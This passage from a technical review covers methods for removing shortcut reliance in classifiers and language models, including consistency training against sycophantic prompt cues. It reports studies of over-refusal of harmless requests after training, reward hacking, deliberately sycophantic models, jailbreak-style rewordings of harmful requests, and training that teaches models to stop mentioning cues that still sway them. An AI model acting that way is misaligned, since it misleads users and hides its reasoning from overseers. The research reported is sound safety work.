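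Probability theory justifies the product if the shortcut feature and the rest of the input are independent once the label is known, and all labels are equally common. The correct label probabilities are then proportional to the product of the label probabilities given each of these two parts of the input alone. The biased model already supplies the probabilities given the shortcut, which leaves the main model to learn from the rest of the input.

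Clark and colleagues also tested what happens when this assumption fails. They put a token that named a label before each hypothesis, and a second marker showed whether that token was reliable or random. When the token was random, a model trained with the product should have given the named label a probability of about 33%, but it gave 22.5%. It had learned to avoid the named label even though the token carried no information. The film-review classifier that came to treat Adam Sandler's name as praise overcorrected in a similar way. Clark and colleagues avoided the problem with a variant called learned-mixin, in which the main model learns how far to trust the biased model on each example.

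### Where the accuracy goes

A simpler experiment by Clark and colleagues separates two sources of lost accuracy. In this experiment, the token named the correct label in 80% of training examples.

| Training | Token right 80% of the time | Random token |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.5% | 69.4% |
| Reweighting | 82.7% | 75.4% |
| Product of experts | 81.3% | 76.3% |
| Ordinary, with random tokens in training | 78.9% | 78.9% |

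The last row shows how well this network performs without the token. Ordinary training scores 7.6 points more when the token is informative, and a model that ignores the token loses that gain unless it gets better at the task itself. With a random token, however, the product falls 2.6 points short of the last row. Some of this gap may come from remaining reliance on the token, and some from lost training signal. Clark and colleagues note that down-weighting effectively shrinks the training set, since the main model has little need to solve examples that the biased model already handles. They write that, ideally, a model would have to solve those examples by other means.

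Shortcut examples also contain core features. A model can learn about grammar and synonyms, as well as overlap, from a sentence pair with high word overlap.

### Confidence regularization

In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) found that a product-of-experts model lost accuracy on MNLI mostly on the examples that the biased model could solve. Adding the biased model back at test time restored the accuracy but also brought back the poor results on HANS.

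Their alternative, *confidence regularization*, keeps every example and changes its target. They first train a "teacher" in the ordinary way and record its probability t_k for each label. They then soften these probabilities according to b_y, the biased model's probability for the correct label:

target for label k = t_k^(1 − b_y) / Σ_j t_j^(1 − b_y).

A new copy of the model learns to reproduce the targets. Suppose the teacher gives entailment 0.90 and the other labels 0.05 each. If b_y is 0.9, the target becomes 0.40 for entailment and 0.30 for each of the others. If b_y is 0.05, the target for entailment is 0.89. The target for the easy example still favours the right label, so the model can learn from it without being trained to be nearly certain. A developer could soften the targets for cued prompts in the same way.

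Utama and colleagues compared the methods on BERT, using the same biased model throughout. The HANS figures are means over five runs.

| Training | MNLI test | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6% | 61.1% |
| Learned-mixin | 84.3% | 64.9% |
| Product of experts | 83.0% | 69.2% |
| Confidence regularization | 84.7% | 69.1% |

Product of experts raised HANS accuracy by 8.1 points but lowered MNLI accuracy by 1.6, while confidence regularization raised HANS accuracy by 8.0 points with no loss on MNLI. Part of confidence regularization's gain came from training the model to copy a teacher's predictions, which raised HANS accuracy to 64.4% even without softening them. With softening, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy on MNLI was 5.4 points instead of 9.0.

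The 1.6-point drop therefore came from product of experts and was not necessary for the improvement on HANS. But the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy a model would lose by ignoring overlap completely, because the new model still relied on it. On non-entailed pairs whose hypothesis repeats a run of words from the premise, one such model was right 43% of the time, compared with 6% after ordinary training and 36% with product of experts.

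When Utama and colleagues targeted another shortcut, words in the hypothesis that predict the label, the method that improved robustness more did lose more accuracy on the ordinary test. Product of experts raised accuracy on examples where this shortcut fails from 76.8% to 79.8%, but lost 1.8 points on the ordinary test. Confidence regularization raised accuracy on those examples to 78.3% and lost 0.5 points on the ordinary test.

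The trade-off was larger when most training examples fitted the shortcut. Utama and colleagues trained models to detect duplicate questions using QQP, a set of question pairs from Quora. They tested the models on PAWS, whose pairs share most of their words but usually differ in meaning.

| Training | QQP, duplicates | QQP, non-duplicates | PAWS, duplicates | PAWS, non-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
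| Ordinary | 88.4% | 92.5% | 96.9% | 9.8% |
| Product of experts | 80.8% | 93.5% | 71.0% | 49.9% |
| Confidence regularization | 85.0% | 91.5% | 91.0% | 19.8% |

Confidence regularization lost less accuracy than product of experts on duplicates, but it also gained much less on the PAWS non-duplicates. The biased model gave the correct label a probability above 0.8 on 53% of QQP examples, compared with 12% of MNLI examples, so most QQP targets became nearly uniform and gave the model little to learn from. Adding 2,500 PAWS pairs to the training data raised overall PAWS accuracy to 77.1% with confidence regularization and 71.6% with ordinary training.

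Better test results also do not prove that a model has stopped representing the shortcut. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) studied these training methods and found that they make the bias easier to extract from the model's representations.

### Shortcuts in current models

Recent work on BERT-sized classifiers still finds that correcting for shortcuts can lower accuracy. *UNMASK* (2026) searches for shortcuts automatically and then applies product of experts. HANS accuracy rose from 52.4% to 63.8%, while MNLI accuracy fell from 84.6% to 83.7%. On non-entailed pairs with high word overlap, accuracy rose from 9.5% to 54.3%, though it varied widely between runs. Alavi neutralized several shortcuts, one after another, in a classifier trained on MNLI. HANS accuracy first fell from 59.0% to 56.6% and reached 62.3% only after six rounds, so correcting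 one shortcut can again make a model worse on another.

Large language models can do natural language inference without training on MNLI, but they seem able to exploit its shortcuts. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed every noun from the sentence pairs and measured how much of its above-chance accuracy each model kept. They tested eight language models, including Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, along with older classifiers. Systems that answered directly kept 36% to 72% on MNLI but 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose writers tried to fool strong models and so left fewer cues. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, although this comparison used 400 examples per task.

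The models could have produced the same pattern by memorizing test questions, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis created 368 new pairs from text published after September 1, 2026. When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on pairs written in MNLI's style than on pairs written to avoid its known cues. The advantage reversed when the researchers removed the function words that carry those cues. This is good evidence that the models can use cues in the hypothesis when other information is missing, but weaker evidence that they rely on those cues when the sentences are intact. The experiment does not test word overlap.

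The evidence on overlap is less direct. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models usually did better on inference with metaphors when the two sentences shared more words. But the low-overlap versions were paraphrases and may have been harder for other reasons. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that language models also rely on spurious links between sentence structure and subject area, but it did not test reasoning models.

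Fine-tuning can also give a language model a new shortcut. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA 3.1 8B to choose among five diagnoses from a patient description. Some descriptions included an early suggestion, which was correct in 70% of the training examples that had one. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model scored 65.8% without a suggestion and 37.0% with a wrong one. Gao and colleagues then added two terms to the loss. One rewards the correct answer when the prompt also contains sound advice, such as to treat suggestions as hypotheses, and the other penalizes that answer when the prompt contains misleading advice. Tested without any advice in the prompt, the new model scored 68.2% without a suggestion and 45.2% with a wrong one. As with HANS, the gain on misleading examples did not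 require a loss on ordinary ones. However, the tests did not include correct suggestions, and the model may have stopped using those too.

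## Keeping unstable features and relearning how to use them

Down-weighting, like the other methods described so far, makes a model rely less on a shortcut, so the model also loses the benefit of the shortcut where it still works. Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023) argue in *Spuriosity Didn’t Kill the Classifier* that a model can keep an unstable feature if it can adjust how it uses the feature in each new setting. Their method needs only unlabelled examples from the new setting, whereas earlier methods of this kind needed labelled ones.

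### Information loss and transfer loss

A model can lose accuracy in a new setting by ignoring a feature that would have helped, which is *information loss*. It can also lose accuracy by using a feature as it did in training after the feature's relation to the label has changed, which is *transfer loss*. The distinction comes from Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions*. Write f_old(A) for the best prediction from a set of features A in the training setting, and f_new(A) for the best prediction from the same features in the new one. Then

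f_new(all) − f_old(A) = [f_new(A) − f_old(A)] + [f_new(all) − f_new(A)].

The first bracket is the transfer loss and the second is the information loss.

In Coloured MNIST's test environment, the transfer loss is much larger than the information loss. A model that ignores colour scores at most 75%, an information loss of 15 points from the best possible 90%. A model that follows colour as it did in training scores 10%, a transfer loss of 80 points. If colour had stayed 90% reliable, ignoring it would still have lost 15 points, but following it would have lost none.

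Which loss matters more therefore depends on how much the new setting differs from the old one. Magliacane and colleagues tested a method that uses only features whose relation to the target should stay the same. On simulated data, its advantage over ordinary feature selection grew as the difference between the settings increased, and it seemed to do worse than ordinary selection when they were very similar.

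For cases like the bank whose applicants adapt to its decision rule, Góis and colleagues prove that information loss has an upper limit set by the uncertainty about the hidden variable, here the applicant's social background. Transfer loss can grow without limit. Suppose the bank approves loans when the estimated repayment probability reaches τ, and applicants acquire certificates until they just reach it. Each applicant who then defaults adds −log(1 − τ) to the loss, which is 2.3 when τ is 90% and 6.9 when it is 99.9%. This result applies to log loss, which grows as a wrong prediction becomes more confident; both information loss and transfer loss are limited when measured as accuracy.

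In simulations by Góis and colleagues, when the spurious feature was easy to change, a classifier that used it did much worse than one that ignored it. The classifier that used it did slightly better when the causal feature was easy to change instead.

### Stable Feature Boosting

Eastwood and colleagues' method, Stable Feature Boosting, tries to avoid both losses by keeping the unstable feature and relearning how it relates to the label. In the two-bit version of Coloured MNIST, for example, shape matches the label in 75% of images in every setting, and the two classes are equally common. In the new setting, 90% of red images belong to class 1 and 90% of green images to class 0, the reverse of the pattern in training.

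1. In the training environments, the developer trains a stable predictor with a method such as IRM, and a separate unstable predictor on features whose relation to the label varies. In the example, the stable predictor uses shape and gives the class it indicates a probability of 75%.
2. In the new setting, the stable predictor assigns each unlabelled image a probability for each class. These probabilities, or *pseudo-labels*, stand in for the missing labels.
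3. The developer refits the unstable predictor to the pseudo-labels. Among red images, 70% have a shape that indicates class 1, so the average pseudo-label for class 1 is 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.60.
4. A formula corrects this figure for the errors in the pseudo-labels.
5. A second formula combines the stable and the corrected unstable predictions.

For the correction, let Y be the true label, U the unstable feature and Ŷ a label drawn at random with the probabilities from step 2. Let ε₀ and ε₁ be the shares of such labels that are correct in class 0 and class 1. Then

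P(Y = 1 | U) = [P(Ŷ = 1 | U) + ε₀ − 1] / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1).

In the example, a drawn label is correct with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625 in either class. The corrected probability for red images is (0.60 + 0.625 − 1) / 0.25 = 0.90, which is the true probability. The developer can calculate ε₀ and ε₁ from the stable predictor's probabilities, without any true labels, if the predictor is calibrated, meaning it is right 75% of the time when it gives a probability of 75%.

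The last step multiplies odds. With S for the stable feature,

odds(Y = 1 | S, U) = odds(Y = 1 | S) × odds(Y = 1 | U) / odds(Y = 1).

Dividing by the overall odds of class 1 avoids counting them twice. For a red image whose shape indicates class 1, the odds are 3 × 9 = 27, or a probability of 96%. If the shape indicates class 0, the odds are 1/3 × 9 = 3, or 75%, and the prediction follows the colour. Product of experts also multiplies the predictions of two models, but the developer discards the biased model before testing, whereas Stable Feature Boosting keeps both.

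### The conditions it needs

The first condition is that S is stable, so P(Y | S) is the same in every setting. The second is that the two features are independent once the label is known:

P(S, U | Y) = P(S | Y) × P(U | Y) within each setting.

In other words, among images of the same class, colour gives no information about shape. The pseudo-labels are then wrong equally often for red and green images of that class, so one pair of error rates is enough for the correction. The third condition is that S is informative, meaning that P(Y | S) differs from P(Y). This is equivalent to ε₀ + ε₁ > 1. Without it, the correction would divide by zero.

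Eastwood and colleagues prove that if these conditions hold and the refitted predictor learns to predict the pseudo-labels, the combined predictor approaches the best possible one for the new setting as the number of unlabelled examples grows.

The method fails when the label depends on the two features jointly. In a counterexample from Eastwood and colleagues, S and U are independent fair coin flips, and Y is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Neither feature predicts Y alone, even though the two together determine it. The stable predictor therefore assigns every example a 50% probability that Y is 1, and its pseudo-labels contain no information about Y.

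Another of their examples shows that an informative stable feature is not enough to learn how to use the unstable one. With the same coin flips, let Y be 1 exactly when S and U are both 1 in one case, and exactly when S is 1 and U is 0 in the other. In both cases, Y is 1 half the time when S is 1 and never when S is 0. The unlabelled data are also identical, so no method that has only the stable relation and unlabelled data can tell the two cases apart. Yet U = 1 is evidence for class 1 in the first case and rules it out in the second.

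### Why a weak stable predictor can be enough

The refitted predictor can be much more accurate than the stable predictor that supplied its labels. The stable predictor's errors are spread over red and green images in a known way, so they average out over many images and the correction removes their effect. If the stable predictor is less accurate, the pseudo-labels are more weakly related to colour, and the developer needs more images to detect the relationship.

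The table shows the same calculation for weaker stable predictors, with colour still 90% informative. The last column gives the number of red images needed to reduce the standard error of the corrected probability to 5 percentage points.

| Accuracy of the stable predictor | Average pseudo-label on red images | Divisor in the correction | Corrected probability | Red images needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
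| 75% | 0.600 | 0.25 | 90% | about 340 |
| 60% | 0.516 | 0.04 | 90% | about 2,400 |
| 51% | 0.50016 | 0.0004 | 90% | about 250,000 |

More images cannot correct the error caused by poor calibration. If the stable predictor is right 60% of the time but gives probabilities of 65%, the corrected figure for red images is 77% instead of 90%. If it gives probabilities of 55%, the formula returns 130%, which the algorithm caps at 100%.

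### Results on images

In the usual Coloured MNIST test environment, Eastwood and colleagues report accuracies of 27.9% for ordinary training, 69.7% for IRM and 88.1% for Stable Feature Boosting. A model trained on labelled images from the test environment reached 89.9%, so Stable Feature Boosting recovered nearly all of the information in the colour.

They also varied how often the colour matched the label. The table includes a simpler alternative, which retrains the IRM model on its own pseudo-labels without a correction. The last row is the calculated best score for someone who knows how reliable the colour is.

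| Colour matches the label in | 100% | 90% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 10% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.5% | 88.5% | 70.6% | 52.5% | 34.7% | 16.4% | 7.6% |
| IRM | 70.6% | 70.3% | 70.2% | 69.9% | 69.7% | 69.6% | 69.4% |
| IRM, retrained on its own pseudo-labels | 99.6% | 89.4% | 68.7% | 63.5% | 67.5% | 87.2% | 98.2% |
| Stable Feature Boosting | 100.0% | 90.5% | 71.0% | 69.2% | 71.2% | 88.7% | 98.9% |
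| Best possible | 100% | 90% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 90% | 100% |

Ordinary training did worse at 10% here than in the first comparison. Stable Feature Boosting gains most over IRM where the colour is highly informative in either direction, and loses less than a point where the colour carries no information. Simple retraining does almost as well at the extremes but loses more than six points in the middle, because the model learns to rely on a colour that predicts little.

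The correction and the calibration both improved accuracy. Adaptation with neither raised accuracy in the usual test environment from 70.6% to 78.0%. Adding both raised it to 84.9%, and repeating the pseudo-labelling for five rounds raised it to 88.7%, although the proof does not cover repeated rounds. As in the earlier work on IRM, the researchers chose settings based on performance in the test environment. They also switched off the penalty that encourages shape and colour to be independent given the label, because they knew this was already true.

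Two image datasets without planted shortcuts give a more realistic test. PACS contains seven kinds of object in four visual styles, and the models were trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. The task in Camelyon17 is to detect whether a tissue image contains a tumour, and the test images come from a hospital that is not in the training data.

| Test images | Ordinary training | IRM | Stable Feature Boosting, before adapting | Stable Feature Boosting |
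|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, photographs | 93.0% | 93.3% | 93.7% | 95.8% |
| PACS, art | 79.3% | 78.7% | 78.1% | 80.4% |
| PACS, cartoons | 74.3% | 75.4% | 73.7% | 76.6% |
| PACS, sketches | 65.4% | 65.6% | 69.7% | 71.8% |
| Camelyon17 | 90.2% | 90.2% | 89.8% | 90.3% |

Adapting to the new style added between 2.1 and 2.9 points on PACS, far less than on Coloured MNIST, though the gain appeared in all four styles. It made almost no difference on Camelyon17. Ordinary training and IRM had both scored about 70% on that dataset in earlier work, and a lower learning rate with earlier stopping raised both to about 90%. Eastwood and colleagues expect their method to help only where enforcing stability helps, and IRM did no better than ordinary training on Camelyon17.

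The method also worked on a synthetic dataset that violates the independence condition, scoring 88.6% compared with 69.6% for IRM and 11.6% for ordinary training. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the violation may be mild or the condition stricter than necessary. Another possible explanation is that the network builds its unstable feature from the whole input. In this dataset, a simple combination of the two raw inputs is independent of the stable input given the label, so the learned features may satisfy the condition even though the raw inputs do not.

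### What the method would need for a user's suggestions

Eastwood and colleagues did not test language models, so applying their method to prompts is an inference from the theory. The model's uncued answer would be the stable prediction, the user's suggestion the unstable feature, and each user a new setting. To estimate how reliable a user is, the model would compare that user's suggestions with its own uncued answers over many questions and correct for its own error rate.

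Take the earlier example of two-option questions, a model that is right 60% of the time and a user who is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree on 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of questions. With m for the rate of agreement and a for the model's accuracy, the user's reliability is

r = (m + a − 1) / (2a − 1) = (0.56 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.20 = 0.80.

A model could estimate a user's reliability from how often the user's suggestions match its own answers. Suppose the model is right on 60% of two-choice questions and its errors are independent of the user's. It would agree with a user who is right 80% of the time on 56% of questions, and with a user who is right 30% of the time on 46%. Because these rates are so close, estimating the first user's reliability to within a standard error of 10 points would take about 600 questions, and few conversations contain hundreds of suggestions.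 A model that is right 90% of the time would need only about 30, but it has less to gain from the user's help. Pooling many users would supply enough data but would give only their average reliability, which a developer could instead build into the training targets.

A language model might not need a separate refitting step to use such evidence. In *Context is Environment*, Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023) trained models to use unlabelled examples as they arrive, which improved performance in new environments. A language model could similarly adapt to earlier turns of a conversation, but a single suggestion with no history gives it almost nothing to adapt to.

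The user's errors would also have to be independent of the model's once the correct answer is known. Suppose a user copies every suggestion from another chatbot that gives the same answers as the 60% model. The user and the model would then agree on every question, and the formula would return 300%, which the algorithm would cut to 100%. The model would treat the user's suggestions as certain, although the user is right only 60% of the time and adds no information. Partial overlap between their errors would also inflate the estimate.

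## Consistency training against biasing prompt cues

Like Stable Feature Boosting, consistency training starts from a prediction that ignores the unstable feature, in this case the model's answer without the cue. It then trains the model to keep that answer when the cue is present, instead of learning how informative the cue is, so it does not require an estimate of the user's reliability. The four main methods differ in what they make the same with and without the cue: the response text, the network's internal activations, its attention patterns, or how often the model gives the suggested answer.

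### Training on the model's own uncued response

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues developed on GPT-3.5-Turbo, has three steps.

1. The developer gives the model a question without a cue and records the whole response. In one training example, Jane thinks that today is March 11, 2002, but it is actually March 12, and the question asks for the date one week ago. GPT-3.5 reasoned that it had to subtract seven days from the actual date, and chose option D, March 5.
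2. A program adds a cue for a randomly selected option. In this example it added "If you ask me, my answer would be E", where E was March 6.
3. The developer fine-tunes the model to produce the response from step 1 when it receives the prompt from step 2.

If y is the recorded response, the last step minimizes

−log p(y | prompt with the cue),

where p is the probability that the model in training gives to that text. The response includes the reasoning, so the model learns to reason as if the cue were absent as well as to give the same answer.

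The training target is the model's own answer, whether right or wrong. If GPT-3.5 had miscounted and chosen C, the target would have been C, even with a cue that named D. When GPT-3.5 reasoned before answering, it was right on 91% of questions from the easiest source and 59% from the hardest, so about four in ten targets from the hardest source were wrong. But BCT doesn't require an answer key, so developers can use it on questions whose answers nobody has checked.

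Chua and colleagues trained on 10,000 such examples, half with written reasoning and half with only an answer. They used 64 paraphrases of the cue, varied its position in the prompt, and sometimes had the user reject an option instead of suggesting one. To preserve the model's general abilities, they added 10,000 ordinary instructions with GPT-3.5's own responses.

### Results on GPT-3.5

The tests used questions from four datasets that were not in the training data. Chua and colleagues measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong option when a cue pointed to it than when there was no cue. When the cue was a user's suggestion, the model before BCT chose that option 35.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% without the cue, a difference of 23 percentage points. BCT reduced the difference by 86%, to 3 points. A control model, which they fine-tuned on uncued prompts and its own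 responses to them, still showed a difference of 16 points.

They also tested eight kinds of bias that were absent from training:

| Source of bias | Untrained | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's suggestion (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Worked example with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Black square next to an option | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Irrelevant fact about an option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
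| Outcome of a bet, when judging the decision | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| Wrong earlier answer attributed to the model | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Argument for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two responses | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight untrained biases | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The figures are in percentage points, except those for "Are you sure?" and response order, which are the percentage of answers that changed. BCT reduced the average for the untrained biases by 37% and the control reduced it by 12%, so about a third of BCT's reduction did not depend on training with cues.

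The two weakest results fit the idea that BCT teaches a model to disregard a piece of text. Chua and colleagues suggest that the order of two responses is hard to ignore because there are no biasing words to skip, and that a bad argument not only points to an option but also gives the model faulty steps to copy. Variety in the training cues also mattered, as it did for edited reviews and sentence pairs. Training with a single wording of the suggestion reduced untrained biases by only 20%. Even with all the paraphrases, BCT did not make the model's answers more stable when the question itself was reworded.

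BCT also reduced errors that a reader would struggle to notice. Chua and colleagues read responses to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects. The share of responses that argued coherently for the wrong option favoured by the cue fell from 27.2% before training to 15.1% after BCT.

The measured side effects were mostly small. Accuracy on uncued questions was 62.9% for the untrained model, 61.5% after BCT and 61.1% for the control, so fine-tuning in general could explain the drop. Performance on an instruction-following benchmark did not drop.

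The exception was a set of three tasks that mostly require a model to reproduce a user's mistakes, for example by repeating a text with its errors intact. Accuracy on these fell from 52.4% to 45.0%, compared with 49.5% for the control. Chua and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to ignore instructions that only looked misleading. This resembles the damage IRM did to the film-review classifier. Training a model to ignore a user's words when they are a biasing cue can also weaken its response to them when they are part of the task.

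### Matching internal activations

BCT constrains a model's output but not the computation that produces it. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) proposed activation consistency training (ACT), which acts on the network's intermediate results. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, to which every layer adds. ACT trains the model to produce the same numbers, called activations, with the cue as without it.

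Write h(l, t) for the activations of the model in training after layer l at token t of the cued prompt, and h₀(l, t) for those of the original model at the matching token of the uncued prompt. The loss is

average over l and t of ‖h(l, t) − h₀(l, t)‖²,

the squared distance between the two lists. The original activations stay fixed as a target. Unlike BCT, ACT does not use the response at all.

The two prompts have different lengths, so ACT compares only the tokens they share at the end. If the user says "I like answer A, but what do you think?" before the question, the shared ending includes the whole question. If the suggestion comes last, the shared ending is little more than the tokens that close the prompt. Irpan and colleagues chose this restriction because training on every token was unstable.

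They first checked that matching activations could work. While Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, processed a prompt with a wrong suggestion, they overwrote its activations with those from the uncued prompt. The model then avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Overwriting a single layer raised the figure to only 65%. ACT is meant to make the network produce the uncued activations by itself.

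The table compares ACT with BCT on four Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger commercial model from 2025. "Resistance" is the share of MMLU questions on which the model avoided a wrong answer the user suggested. "Accuracy" is the score on MMLU questions without a cue.

| Model | Resistance: untrained | ACT | BCT | Accuracy: untrained | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 64.0% | 61.7% | 61.0% | 58.6% | 61.6% |
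| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% | 65.9% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% | 81.4% | 83.3% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% | 90.3% | 87.8% | 89.1% |

On the Gemma models, both methods raised resistance by 10 to 15 points, usually without lowering uncued accuracy. Gemini already resisted most wrong suggestions, so it had less room to improve. On Gemini, ACT raised resistance by 0.7 points and lowered accuracy by 2.5, while BCT raised resistance by 3.2 points and lowered accuracy by 1.2.

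The two methods changed the network in different ways despite their similar scores. In Gemma 3 4B, BCT pushed the activations for cued and uncued prompts further apart, even as it made the responses more alike.

The target responses have to come from the model being trained. When Irpan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini on responses that GPT-3.5 had written for the same questions, its accuracy on prompts without cues dropped from 90.3% to 66.4%, and its resistance to the cues also fell.

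Neither column of results can show a loss on correct cues. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without a cue, and neither ever switches to a wrong suggestion. Their resistance and accuracy scores are identical. If the user then suggests the correct option every time, a model that ignores all cues still answers 60 questions correctly, while one that accepts half of the corrections it needs answers 80. Irpan and colleagues also used these two measures to choose among training runs, so their selection did not favour models that accept correct suggestions. The tests by Chua and colleagues could not detect a loss on correct cues either. Gupta and colleagues later addressed this by testing all four methods on such cues.

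### Refusing harmless requests

Irpan and colleagues did find a cost when they applied the same methods to refusals. A model that refuses a harmful request in plain wording should also refuse it in any other wording, so they trained models to respond to altered versions as they did to the plain one. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT cut the share of altered harmful requests that the model answered from 57.5% to 5.7%, and ACT cut it to 38.1%.

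They then tested the models on harmless requests that look harmful. Averaged over two test sets, the untrained model answered 93.8% of them, the ACT model 88.3% and the BCT model 75.5%. The test sets contained only 191 requests in total. The drop for ACT is within the margin of error, but the drop for BCT exceeds it.

Irpan and colleagues speculate that ACT taught the model to flag fewer requests as unsafe but to be right more often when it did. They attribute part of BCT's loss of helpfulness to how they chose the final model, since other BCT runs lost less helpfulness, with a smaller gain in safety. They also didn't mix in harmless requests that the model should answer, which is a standard precaution. The training set contained only requests that the original model had refused in their plain form, so every BCT target was a refusal, and a model could reduce its training loss partly by refusing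 more often. BERT made a comparable mistake after McCoy and colleagues trained it on data in which passive premises appeared only in non-entailed pairs.

Irpan and colleagues warn that models trained to ignore irrelevant information may learn to ignore too much. They note that their tests were not exhaustive and that both methods may harm attention to detail more than the results indicate.

### Matching attention patterns and answer rates

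Attention consistency training (AttCT) acts on attention, the step at which a cue enters the computation. In each layer of a language model, several attention heads determine how much information each token takes from itself and earlier tokens by dividing a total weight of 1 among them. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, train the model to divide these weights over the text shared by the cued and uncued prompts as it would without the cue. Their loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of weights, averaged over layers, heads and tokens. This divergence is zero when the sets are identical and has a fixed upper limit. Before training, a wrong suggestion made five open-weight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters choose the suggested option 20 to 52 percentage points more often. AttCT reduced this increase to 0 to 9 points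 and changed uncued accuracy by less than 2 points. BCT did much worse in this comparison and had almost no effect on Gemma 3 4B, where Irpan and colleagues had found it as good as ACT, so the ranking may depend on training settings. AttCT helped much less on a separate test of agreement with users' stated views, where 50% would indicate no bias. The five models scored 88% to 94% before training and 79% to 90% after it.

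Rate matching (RMCT) constrains only the final answer. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, point out that a BCT target never mentions the cue, because the model wrote it without seeing one. BCT can therefore teach a model to stop mentioning a cue that still sways it. RMCT instead samples many responses to each prompt and uses reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded responses more likely. Let c be the share of responses that give the suggested answer with the cue, and u the share without it. A response to the cued prompt receives the reward

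−(c − u)(T − c),

where T is 1 if it gives the suggested answer and 0 if it does not. If c is 40% and u is 5%, a response that follows the cue receives −0.35 × 0.60 = −0.21, and any other response receives +0.14. The rewards shrink to zero as the two rates converge. The formula does not include the correct answer, so a correct cue that raised the rate from 5% to 40% would bring the same penalty.

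Imran and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT OSS 20B to resist arguments for wrong options, then tested them on much harder questions. BCT reduced the influence of the trained cue more than RMCT did. On five other kinds of cue, the two methods did equally well on Llama, but only RMCT lowered the cues' average influence on GPT OSS. When a cue changed an answer, both models were much less likely to mention the cue after BCT. RMCT largely avoided this problem, although GPT OSS mentioned the trained cue less often. RMCT needed only 64 questions, compared with 2,048 for BCT, but it sampled 256 responses to each.

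### Entrenching an existing fault

All these methods assume that the model behaves well without the cue. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that consistency training could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe, so they kept only refusal examples where the original behaviour was safe. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested what happens when the assumption fails, using open-weight models they had deliberately made faulty.

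They fine-tuned models to be sycophantic, using conversations in which a user proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers and asks whether it is right. The user was right in every training example (a cue reliability of 100%), and the models learned to confirm wrong proposals too. Consistency training then made this worse on average. ACT raised the rate at which models confirmed wrong answers by 18.8 percentage points, and reduced it in only 2 of 20 runs. BCT raised it by 10.0 points, but the direction varied enough between runs that the result was not statistically significant.

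The same training also reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. The rate fell by 55.2 points with ACT and 48.5 with BCT. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses behaviour that varies from prompt to prompt and reinforces behaviour that is already stable, such as a habit of agreeing. They also gave some models a shortcut for rating restaurant reviews, based on words such as "ambiance". Reliance on the shortcut rose by 9.5 points with ACT and fell by 13.2 with BCT, but neither change was consistent enough across runs to be significant.

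The sycophancy result is compatible with the gains on Gemma and Gemini. Africa and Mani explain that those models usually gave sound answers to uncued prompts, whereas their own sycophantic models were often sycophantic on uncued prompts too, so the training targets contained sycophancy. In their experiments, averaged over consistency methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in Llama models that had only been pretrained but barely changed in versions that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Most chatbots have had this instruction training, so the danger is greatest for developers who apply consistency training early, before other training has reduced sycophancy.

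A training target that works for one problem can be wrong for another. When Gautam and colleagues used BCT to keep Gemma 3 27B calm after users repeatedly rejected its answers, the share of harmful requests it answered in a separate test rose from 49% to 87%. They suggest that the model had learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is wrong when it should refuse.

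## Testing consistency-trained models on correct cues

Gupta and colleagues tested whether models still benefit from correct cues after consistency training, a question the original evaluations had left out. They applied BCT, ACT, AttCT and RMCT to two small open-weight models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions.

Each training prompt contained a user's suggested answer, which was correct for 239 of the questions. The models had to reply with a single letter and no reasoning. The suggestion always came before the question, because ACT compares only the text after the cue and would otherwise have missed part of the question.

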